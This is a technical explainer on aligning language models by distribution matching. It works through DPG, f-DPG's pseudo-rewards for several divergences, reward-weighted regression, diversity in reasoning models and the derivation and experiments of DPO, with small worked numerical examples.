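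The difference from reinforcement learning was larger. Khalifa and colleagues trained models to write texts that a classifier would label "very positive", then drew 10,000 samples from each. REINFORCE with P as its reward produced the same sentence all 10,000 times: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" PPO with a KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times. The samples listed for DPG each appeared once. The PPO result does not show that KL penalties fail in general, because a higher β would hold the model closer to GPT-2 and PPO training was also unstable in these runs.

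### A baseline, and a question about divergences

P/π_θ takes the place of the reward in DPG, but Korbak and colleagues show that DPG differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The average of P/π_θ over the policy's own texts is Σ_y π_θ(y) · P(y)/π_θ(y) = Z for every policy, so training cannot raise it.

They used the same fact to choose a baseline. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, typically the average reward, to reduce noise in the gradient. For DPG the natural baseline is Z, which does not change during training, so samples from every stage can help to estimate it. In the three-answer example, the ratios at the start of training are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Without a baseline, every sample raises the probability of its own answer, by different amounts. Subtracting Z = 2.79 turns the ratios into −1.79, −0.07 and 4.60, so a sample of A now lowers the probability of A.

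On the task of writing texts with the word "amazing", DPG with the baseline and batches of 256 texts reached a 50% success rate after a million samples. With batches of 2,048, it needed four million. Without the baseline, DPG never reached 50% with small batches.

By 2022 the field had two methods that differed in both target and divergence. RLHF minimises reverse KL to the reward-tilted target, and DPG minimises forward KL to a target that the designer writes down. Korbak, Perez and Buckley recommended choosing the target and the divergence separately, because a model can fail either by approximating the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly. Go and colleagues followed this advice by holding the target fixed and varying the divergence.

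### Three kinds of target

Go and colleagues used three forms of target, each for a different kind of preference.

| Preference | Example | Unnormalised target P(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The text contains a given word | π_ref(y) b(y), where b is 1 or 0 |
| Scalar | A classifier scores how positive the text is | π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) |
| Distributional | Half of the biographies are about women | π_ref(y) exp(Σ_i λ_i φ_i(y)) |

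STaR and related methods aim for the yes-or-no target when they filter a model's answers for correctness. The scalar target is the reward-tilted target, and the distributional target has the same form, with the λs in place of 1/β.

In the sentiment task, Go and colleagues use the scalar reward r = log φ(y), where φ(y) is the classifier's probability that text y is positive. They set β = 0.1, so the factor exp(r/β) equals φ¹⁰. A text with a score of 0.9 therefore keeps about 35% of its original weight, and a text with a score of 0.5 keeps 0.1%. The logarithm comes from assuming that a judge picks one of several texts with probability proportional to φ, in which case log φ is the reward that fits the judge's choices. For two texts, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

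### One gradient for every f-divergence

The central result in f-DPG is a formula for the gradient of any f-divergence between the model and the target:

∇D_f(π_θ‖p) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) ∇log π_θ(y) ].

If the target gives every text some probability, the proof has three steps.

1. Write the divergence as a sum over texts, D_f(π_θ‖p) = Σ_y p(y) f(π_θ(y)/p(y)).

2. Differentiate each term with the chain rule. The factor p(y) in front cancels the 1/p(y) from inside f, which leaves Σ_y f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) ∇π_θ(y).

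3. Replace ∇π_θ(y) with π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), which turns the sum into an average over the model's own texts.

Texts with p(y) = 0 need separate treatment because the ratio π_θ/p is infinite for them. Together they add f′(∞) times the model's probability of writing such a text to the divergence, where f′(∞) is the slope that f approaches as its argument grows. Differentiating this gives the same formula with f′(∞) in place of f′(π_θ/p). The theorem also requires that the set of texts the model can write either contains every text with p(y) > 0 or stays fixed during training. Language models meet this condition because they give every text some probability.

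REINFORCE raises the average reward by following E[r ∇log π_θ]. To lower the divergence, f-DPG follows the negative of the gradient above, so −f′(π_θ/p) takes the place of the reward. Go and colleagues call this term a pseudo-reward. The update line in their published pseudocode omits the minus sign, so implementing it as written would increase the divergence.

Subtracting a baseline from the pseudo-reward is harmless here too. Adding c(t − 1) to f(t) shifts f′ by the constant c but leaves the divergence unchanged, because the ratio π_θ/p averages to 1 under p.

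### Four pseudo-rewards

Let u = p(y)/π_θ(y), so u is above 1 for texts the model writes too rarely and below 1 for texts it writes too often. The pseudo-reward is a different function of u for each divergence. Columns A, B and C give the pseudo-rewards at the start of training in the three-answer example, where u is 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65. The reverse KL row omits a constant of −1.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | A | B | C | u = 100 | u = 0 |
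|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | 0.36 | 0.97 | 2.65 | 100 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log u | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log((1 + u)/2) | −0.39 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 3.9 | −0.69 |

With forward KL, a single text to which the model gives far too little probability can outweigh the rest of the batch, while texts that the target excludes get a pseudo-reward only slightly lower than texts the model writes somewhat too often. With reverse KL, the pseudo-reward grows slowly at large values of u but falls without limit as u approaches zero, so the model mainly learns to avoid texts that the target makes unlikely. Reverse KL can't be used with yes-or-no targets because the texts with zero probability make it infinite.

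The total variation pseudo-reward depends only on whether u is above or below 1, not on how far. This prevents extreme values but makes the pseudo-reward erratic near the target, where a text with u = 1.01 gets +½ and a text with u = 0.99 gets −½. The Jensen-Shannon pseudo-reward grows only logarithmically for texts to which the policy gives too little probability, and it never drops below −log 2, about −0.69.

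### Estimating the normaliser

Computing u requires p and therefore Z. Minimising the forward or reverse KL doesn't require an estimate of Z, because Z only scales the forward KL pseudo-reward by a constant factor and adds a constant to the reverse KL one. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon do require an estimate, because their pseudo-rewards depend on how large u is relative to 1.

Go and colleagues estimate Z using the identity behind the DPG baseline, Z = E_{y∼π_θ}[P(y)/π_θ(y)]. The identity holds for every policy, so they keep a running average of P/π_θ over all the texts sampled since training began. In the example, sampling A from the reference model contributes 1, B 2.72 and C 7.39, and the average is 2.79. Once the policy has reached the target, every sample contributes exactly 2.79. Unlike samples from a fixed reference model, the policy's samples shift towards the rare texts with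 high rewards as training succeeds.

For a yes-or-no reward, the true Z is the word's original frequency, so the estimates of Z can be checked against it. They converged to the true value, and models trained with the estimate did not differ significantly from models trained with the true Z.

A single running average works when there is a single target, but if each prompt has its own target, each also has its own Z(x).

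### Forward KL and reward-weighted regression

Sampling from any proposal q that covers the target, the forward KL gradient is

∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −(1/Z) E_{y∼q}[ (P(y)/q(y)) ∇log π_θ(y) ].

This is the gradient of weighted maximum likelihood on texts from q, with weights P/q. If the target is the reward-tilted distribution P = π_ref exp(r/β) and q is the reference model, π_ref cancels and the weight is exp(r/β). Training towards this target by forward KL is then the same computation as reward-weighted regression on reference-model samples. DPG has the same objective but samples from a different distribution.

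The table shows the three-answer example with three sources of samples. The second is a half-trained policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35.

| Samples come from | Weight P/q | Weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | exp(r/β) | 1.0, 2.7, 7.4 |
| Policy in training | π_ref exp(r/β)/π_θ | 1.5, 2.5, 4.2 |
| The target itself | Z | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 |

In every row, an answer's frequency times its weight equals P(y), so all three give the same gradient on average. With samples from the target, the weights are equal and the method is ordinary supervised training, as Khalifa and colleagues note. The table omits the 2007 robot algorithm because its target changed in every round.

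The noise differs a lot between the rows. About 8 in every million texts from GPT-2 contain the word "Wikileaks", and weighted regression on reference samples would learn only from those. If the policy already uses the word half the time, half of its samples are useful. Sampling from the policy has its own risk, because π_θ is in the denominator. A text whose probability under the policy has fallen almost to zero gets an enormous weight if it is sampled. Weights on reference samples cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward.

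Go and colleagues list Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper among earlier uses of forward KL in reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues call advantage-weighted regression perhaps the most similar method to DPG and RLHF, since it also fits its network by minimising forward KL.

### Thirteen tasks

The experiments compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks: one on sentiment, eight on including a given word (four words, each with a yes-or-no and a scalar target), two on bias, one on summaries and one on code. Most tasks used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Go and colleagues tuned the training settings for forward KL and reused them for the other divergences, which gave forward KL an advantage.

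The table below gives results for the sentiment task and for the single-word tasks, averaged over words. Entropy measures how varied the texts are. Self-BLEU measures overlap between texts from the same model, so a lower value means more diversity. Perplexity measures how unlikely the texts are under another language model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

| Divergence minimised | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: Self-BLEU | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: share of texts with the word |
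|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 0.45 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 0.60 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 0.66 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 0.60 |

On sentiment, the reverse KL model earned the highest classifier scores and moved furthest from GPT-2. Its texts were individually more fluent but more similar to each other. The difference in Self-BLEU is larger than the variation of about 0.01 between repeated runs, but the difference in entropy is within the variation between runs. The model's reverse KL fell to a very low value, but its other three divergences did not. The models trained with forward KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon lowered all four divergences.

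In the word tasks, the forward KL model used the required word least often. It even ended further from the target in forward KL than the models trained to minimise other divergences. Success rates varied by 0.09 to 0.20 between runs, so the order of the other three models is uncertain. Diversity did not differ significantly between the models in these tasks.

For the religious-bias task, a classifier scored how favourably a text portrays a group. Texts about Muslims averaged 0.385 and texts about Christians 0.568, and the goal was to raise the first average to match the second. Training raised the ratio between the two from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, which closes a little over a third of the gap. Total variation did badly on this task because GPT-2 was already close to the target, and the pseudo-reward that jumps between −½ and ½ produced very noisy gradients. On a task where biographies had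 to be about science, with as many about women as about men, reverse KL came closest to the goals and forward KL did worst.

The summarisation task used Google's T5 model on news articles. A summary counted as acceptable if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them appeared in the article. During training, the share of names that appeared in the article rose, as did the overlap with human-written summaries, which were not used in training. Minimising Jensen-Shannon divergence brought the model closer to the target than minimising forward KL. The results on code were similar. More of the generated Python functions compiled, and they broke fewer style rules.

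Go and colleagues were surprised that the variant trained to minimise a given divergence scored best on that divergence in only a few cases. Usually one or two variants came closest to the target by every measure. Across the tasks, reverse KL gave high alignment but little diversity, and forward KL gave the opposite. No variant beat Jensen-Shannon on both alignment and diversity at once, and Go and colleagues recommend it as a default.

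### Why forward KL did badly

Go and colleagues tested whether forward KL's weak results came from the network's limits or from noisy training. They took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. Both models have the same architecture, so the network could represent the target. Training with total variation and Jensen-Shannon made quick progress. With reverse KL, the model lost diversity at first and then recovered it. With forward KL, the model still lagged, and by one measure it moved away from the target.

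This points to the training process, and Go and colleagues blame the large variance of the forward KL pseudo-reward. The size of the variance is weak evidence on its own, because multiplying f by 10 multiplies the pseudo-reward by 10 without changing the problem, and Adam, the optimiser they used, largely cancels such changes of scale. With a yes-or-no target, forward KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon even start out in the same direction. At the first step every text with the word has the same u and every other text has u = 0, so the pseudo-rewards are proportional after subtracting the baseline. They stop being proportional later, when the model undersamples some texts with the word far more than others and forward KL gives those texts most of the weight. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL remained behind even with 2,048 texts per batch, so batch size does not explain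 the whole gap.

With reverse KL, diversity fell early in training but recovered when the network could match the target. On the sentiment task it did not recover, which fits the view that reverse KL drops part of a target the network cannot fully represent.

### What models of this size leave open

Go and colleagues tested the effect of model size on the sentiment task, using GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher, and the ranking of the divergences stayed the same. Go and colleagues expect the findings to hold for even larger models, but their evidence comes from one task and a thirteenfold range of sizes, and all the models were small by 2023 standards.

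The texts were also short, at most 40 tokens in the GPT-2 tasks. Length matters because u is a ratio of probabilities of whole texts. If the log-probabilities under the target and the model differ by 0.1 per token, u is about 55 for a text of 40 tokens and about 10⁴³ for one of 1,000. Forward KL would be unworkable on long answers without a limit on u, and even the logarithmic pseudo-rewards would reach about 100.

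The rewards came from classifiers, word searches and simple programs, and no person judged the outputs. Many sampled texts with a perfect sentiment score are barely coherent, such as a garbled cereal review from the reverse KL model. "Alignment" in these experiments therefore means agreement with a classifier, and the experiments cannot show how the choice of divergence affects helpfulness or reasoning. The reported divergences are also estimated from samples. If a model has stopped writing one kind of text, a finite sample may contain none of it, and the forward KL estimate will then miss much of that loss.

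### Diversity in reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

The trade-off became more pressing when developers began to train models on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) continued the Naver line of work in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, training models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Diversity matters more here. One valid proof in 256 attempts is enough to prove a theorem, so a model that can try many different approaches may be more useful than one that is usually right on the easier theorems.

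The target distribution is the base model restricted to correct answers, so Z(x) is the base model's success rate on problem x. Exponential weights at a low temperature come close to the same yes-or-no filter, so ordinary reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty has nearly the same target. But it minimises reverse KL, and when the penalty coefficient β is small, the reward term dominates the gradient. At β = 0 the method becomes REINFORCE, which has no term to preserve diversity.

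Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a family of f-divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The pseudo-reward is (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α). The table compares a correct proof, to which the model gives far too little probability, with a wrong proof.

| α | Pseudo-reward | Neglected correct proof, u = 100 | Wrong proof, u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | u − 1 | 99 | −1 |
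| 0.5 | 2(√u − 1) | 18 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 10(u^0.1 − 1) | 5.8 | −10 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | log u | 4.6 | −∞ |

At low α, the pseudo-reward is largest for correct proofs to which the model assigns too little probability. Near α = 1, the penalty for wrong proofs is much larger than any difference in reward between correct ones, and the update approaches REINFORCE with a binary reward for correctness. Because extreme values of u make training noisy at low α, Kruszewski and colleagues cap the pseudo-reward.

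They measured precision as the success rate of a single attempt and coverage as the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Low values of α gave the best coverage of all the methods they compared, and raising α increased precision but reduced coverage. This agrees with the GPT-2 results, here on a task where success is strictly defined. The designer can also adjust the trade-off through α, whereas Go and colleagues offered four fixed settings.

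*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise traces the loss of diversity in reasoning models to reverse KL. It rejects direct minimisation of forward KL because that requires samples from the target, and instead builds a distribution-matching objective on GRPO. DPG's importance weights remove the need for target samples, but they introduce the noise that Go and colleagues found. *Forty Shades of Blue*, published in September 2026, still describes models that settle on a few high-reward answers and neglect others of equal quality.

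Divergences can also be used to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the choice of divergence affects diversity there too. In experiments on a Llama model in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a reverse KL penalty kept the chance of success over many attempts high on the training task but not on other tasks, while a Jensen-Shannon penalty preserved it on both. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) uses a forward KL penalty so that the policy can give probability to answers the reference model never produces.

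*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) returns to matching averages, but with far richer features than the subject of a biography. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each text into a long list of numbers, taken from the copy's internal activations at three depths. Training brings the average list for the model's continuations of a passage close to the list for the real continuation. Each sampled continuation earns reward for resembling the real one and loses some for resembling the model's other samples.

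On coding tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved accuracy but made the model worse at predicting held-out text than it was before training. The feature method was competitive on accuracy and also improved prediction, although the sampled continuations were only 8 tokens long. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty added, the exact optimum is π_ref multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of the features. The distributional target of 2020 has the same form, but here the weights depend on the passage. They left the KL penalty out of their experiments, so the formula gives the optimum of an objective close to the one they trained on.

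## Direct preference optimization and its implicit reward, 2023

Reward-weighted regression and f-DPG both start with a reward or a target distribution and train a policy to fit it. DPO starts with people's choices between answers and has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the reward-tilted target, π_r = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z(x), from earlier work, citing Peters and Schaal on robot arms, Peng and colleagues on advantage-weighted regression, Korbak and colleagues on distribution matching, and Go and colleagues on f-DPG. They note that the formula is hard to use directly because estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. Their new step was to solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) cancels.

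According to the DPO paper's statement of contributions, Archit Sharma started the project's discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote an early analysis connecting it with DPO. Rafael Rafailov derived the DPO objective.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation has three steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the target formula, multiply by β and solve for the reward:

   r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

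   This expresses a reward through the policy that does best under it.

2. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and drops out:

   P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

3. Replace the unknown π_r with a model π_θ, write r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for its implicit reward, and fit it to the preference data by maximum likelihood:

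   L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) ) ].

The result is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with a log-ratio of two language models in place of the score. For each pair, it requires the log-probabilities of both answers under the trained model and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so an engineer can compute its log-probabilities in advance, and training requires no text sampling. The same substitution works when people rank several answers instead of two. Many public datasets contain answers from an unreleased model. For these, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using it as π_ref.

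In the three-answer example, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers C to A 88% of the time. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero and the model predicts 50%. The loss on many such judgements is lowest when the prediction reaches 88%, which requires C's implicit reward to exceed A's by 2. At β = 1, the policy must then multiply the odds of C against A by e², from 0.4 to about 3. At β = 0.5, it must multiply them by e⁴, or about 55. The preference data determine the difference in reward, so a smaller β requires a larger change in the policy.

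SLiC-HF also replaced reinforcement learning with a direct loss on pairs of answers. It trains the model until the log-probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and adds a fine-tuning term to the loss. SLiC-HF compares the two log-probabilities directly, whereas DPO compares how much each has changed from the reference model, which ties DPO's loss to the RLHF objective.

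### Why a log-ratio can represent any reward

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio of two models loses no generality. They call two rewards equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Such a difference, like adding 10 to every reward in the earlier example, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Training therefore only needs to find one reward from the right equivalence class.

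The theorem requires that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. Every class of equivalent rewards then contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives β log(π_r/π_ref), by step 1 of the derivation, and the result stays in the class because it differs from r only by a function of the prompt. No other member has this form. If two policies π and π′ gave equivalent rewards, π′ would equal π times a factor that depends only on the prompt, and that factor must be 1 because each policy's probabilities sum to one.

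In the three-answer example at β = 1, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and log Z is 1.03.

| Answer | True reward | Probability before and after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 → 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 → 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 → 0.53 | 0.97 |

The implicit rewards are the true rewards minus log Z, so the gaps between answers are unchanged. An implicit reward of zero means that an answer is as likely as it was before training. Implicit rewards do not measure how good an answer is in absolute terms, and they are not comparable between prompts. If all three answers were equally terrible or equally excellent, their implicit rewards would all be zero.

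Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, treat the substitution as a well-defined map from a class of equivalent rewards to one policy. The substitution may otherwise look circular, because Z(x) depends on the reward.

The theorem describes what a log-ratio can represent, but training may not achieve it. Zeng and colleagues note that the formula for the optimum assumes the policy can be any distribution, which no real network can be. If the dataset contains only one judgement for a pair, −log σ(u) keeps falling as the gap u grows, so no finite gap minimises the loss on that pair. A separately trained reward model has the same problem, but in DPO the growing gap directly changes the policy. The result depends on how the network generalises between prompts and on when training stops.

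Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence depends on an implicit assumption. They prove that when this assumption fails, the two methods optimise different objectives, and a policy can lower its DPO loss while still giving rejected answers a higher probability than chosen ones. In the example, if C is the chosen answer and A the rejected one, moving from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) lowers the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.54, yet A is still almost twice as likely as C. The exact RLHF optimum at β = 5 also gives A the highest probability, so this alone does not show that DPO has departed from RLHF. Yang and colleagues add explicit constraints to RLHF to rule out such outcomes.

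### The gradient

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

−β σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(chosen) − ∇log π_θ(rejected) ].

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is preferred. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the chosen answer leads by 2, and 0.88 if the rejected answer leads by 2. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have little influence. The formula in the paper's main text is correct, but the appendix swaps the two answers inside σ, which would give those pairs the most influence.

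If many judges compare the same pair and a share p of them prefer one answer, the average push towards that answer is proportional to p − p̂, where p̂ is the model's current prediction of that share. For C against A, this difference starts at 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 and falls to zero when p̂ reaches 0.88. Disagreement between judges therefore stops the gap from growing past that point.

The weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(chosen) and lowers log π_θ(rejected) without this weighting. Nothing limits how far log π_θ(rejected) can fall, and on summarisation the model ended up repeating the word "when" hundreds of times.

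Weighted regression on samples from the reference model has the gradient

−exp(r(x,y)/β) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

DPO cannot learn from a prompt with only one answer, because it needs a second for comparison. Weighted regression can, but its weights are always positive, so it pushes up the probability of even a poor answer, as AWR does with bad actions.

Subtracting a constant from the weights would generally not fix this. The average of ∇log π_θ over a fixed dataset is generally not zero, so the subtraction would change the target. It works for f-DPG because that average is zero over the model's own samples.

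### Dropping, estimating or cancelling Z(x)

Each method therefore has a different way of avoiding the sum over all possible answers.

| Method | What it needs | Treatment of Z(x) | Effect of sampling a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-weighted regression | Recorded actions with returns | Dropped, with a baseline V(s) as partial compensation | Small push up |
| f-DPG | New samples from the model and a score P(y) for each | Estimated by a running average, where the divergence requires it | Push down, after subtracting the baseline |
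| DPO | Pairs with a preference label, and the reference model's probabilities | Cancelled within each pair | Push down, relative to the chosen answer |

DPO cancels the normalising constant Z(x) exactly for every prompt, however few preference pairs the prompt has, because both responses in a pair share the same Z(x). Dropping Z(x) instead would change how much each prompt counts, and estimating it with a running average works only when there is a single target distribution.

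PPO also has to deal with the term β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting it from the reward leaves PPO's optimum unchanged, but that the gradient can be very noisy without the subtraction. Some earlier projects subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the term from one sample. A learned value function can also approximate the term but is hard to train. DPO's implicit reward already has the term subtracted, so it needs no baseline.

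This cancellation has a drawback, because the loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair and not on their size. If the data compare only A and C, the policies (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and (0.02, 0.93, 0.05) over A, B and C have the same loss, because both multiply the odds of C against A by e². The second policy gives the unlabelled answer B a probability of 0.93, an example of likelihood displacement. Weighted regression avoids this because its objective favours high probability for the sampled answers.

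### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, the model had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They used a GPT-2 model to generate four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier to label the preferred completion in each of the six possible pairs. They compared the classifier's average score with the KL divergence from the reference model across 22 training runs. The DPO runs varied β from 0.05 to 5, and the PPO runs varied the permitted KL divergence.

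DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's true scores. That version had more information than DPO, since the labels record which text scored higher but not by how much. The gap therefore shows how poorly PPO optimised the objective in these runs, but it is weaker evidence of how well PPO could do with better tuning.

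GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

People also compared summaries from the two methods directly, and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concise summaries, but only 47% when they did not. DPO's lead is small, since the wording of the instructions can move the result across 50%. Two people judging the same pair of DPO and PPO summaries agreed 65% of the time, so GPT-4's agreement with people, 67% or 70% depending on its instructions, was about as high as could be expected.

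The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat a method that samples 128 answers and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. "Direct Preference Optimization" uses this method as a rough proxy for PPO, because the only PPO model found did no better than the base model.

### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

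PPO's disadvantage was partly due to its being hard to tune. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, cites studies from 2024 in which carefully tuned PPO with an explicit reward model beat DPO. It also concludes that DPO trains more stably, needs less tuning and is less prone to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward rises while the answers get worse.

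*Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) compared DPO with PPO and GRPO on choosing explanations, and its main finding for DPO was also stability. Each choice is a single decision, as in DPO's derivation. The experimenters constructed up to 80 preference pairs per situation from options whose F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, differed by more than a threshold. DPO's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.0006 across random seeds, the lowest of any reinforcement learning variant they tested. They attribute this to the many comparisons per situation and the anchor to the reference model. The task involves no text generation, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

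The case for training agents with DPO is mostly that it costs less. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, whose attempts can involve many expensive searches. Its developers generated several attempts per task, had a language model score them, and paired the two best with the two worst. This gave about 21,000 preference pairs, and training on them required no further interaction.

Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage over DPO when a program can check answers, because DPO was designed for cases where nobody can compute a reward. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods are the natural choice when a verifier or reward function can score several answers to each prompt. Turning those scores into preference pairs discards information, since a pair records which answer was better but not whether either was correct.

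### The implicit reward, token by token

DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as a single action. But an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum over them, with each token contributing

β log( π_θ(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ).

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked whether these contributions are meaningful individually. Suppose answer A in the example is the single token "no", B is "yes" followed by "briefly", and C is "yes" followed by "fully". The table shows the reference model, the reward-tilted target and the implicit reward of each token at β = 1.

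| Token | Reference probability | Target probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| "yes" | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| "briefly", after "yes" | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.52 |
| "fully", after "yes" | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The implicit rewards of an answer's tokens add up to the implicit reward of the whole answer, apart from rounding. Although the judge rated only complete answers, "yes" gets a reward of 0.50 because it leads to better answers on average, and "briefly" gets −0.52 because it leads to the worse of the two remaining answers.

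The general formula is β log(π/π_ref) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), where s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text after it. V is the reward the best policy can still expect, minus its KL penalty. The implicit reward of a token is therefore its advantage. V at the start of the answer is β log Z(x), here 1.03, and after "yes" it is 1.52, which gives the 0.50 in the table. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward spread over the tokens, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy.

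This result concerns the exact optimum. Whether a model trained on ratings of whole answers assigns credit correctly depends on its data, and the evidence is mostly individual examples. In one, a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation was changed so that the offer went from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave low rewards to the altered words and similar rewards to the rest. A few such examples are encouraging but give little evidence of how often credit assignment works.

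A search experiment tested the theory more quantitatively. According to the theory, the answer with the highest reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, is also the one to which the DPO policy gives the highest probability. Beam search finds this answer approximately by keeping several partial answers and extending the most probable ones. With five beams, the model's win rate on 256 summarisation prompts improved by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which suggests that the implicit reward, like an explicit one, becomes unreliable when a search optimises it too strongly.

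### Labelling new data with the implicit reward

Together, a DPO-trained model and its reference model can score any new answer, so they could replace the annotators in another round of training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested this on two DPO-trained models, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. In each round they sampled 16 answers to every prompt and labelled the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then trained with DPO on these pairs, mixed with some of the original preference pairs, which an AI judge had labelled in place of humans. The model from the previous round became the new reference model, so the implicit reward in the second round reflects only how the first round changed the model, not the original preferences.

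The table gives win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Each cell shows the results after one round and after two.

| Further training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| DPO again on the original pairs | 13.4, then 5.0 | 20.2, then 21.0 |
| Pairs labelled by prompting the model as a judge | 15.4, then 14.1 | 20.3, then 21.8 |
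| Pairs labelled by implicit reward | 19.0, then 20.7 | 25.1, then 27.6 |

Zephyr's collapse to 5.0 shows that running DPO for too long on a fixed set of pairs can badly degrade a model, although Llama kept improving slightly. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose β for each method by its performance on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

These gains required a correction to the raw implicit reward, which favoured long answers so strongly that the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to length, set so that the average difference in length was close to zero. In a test on Zephyr without the original pairs, labels from the raw implicit reward raised the win rate only from 12.7 to 13.3, while labels with the length penalty raised it to 18.9. Improvement stopped after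 about three rounds.

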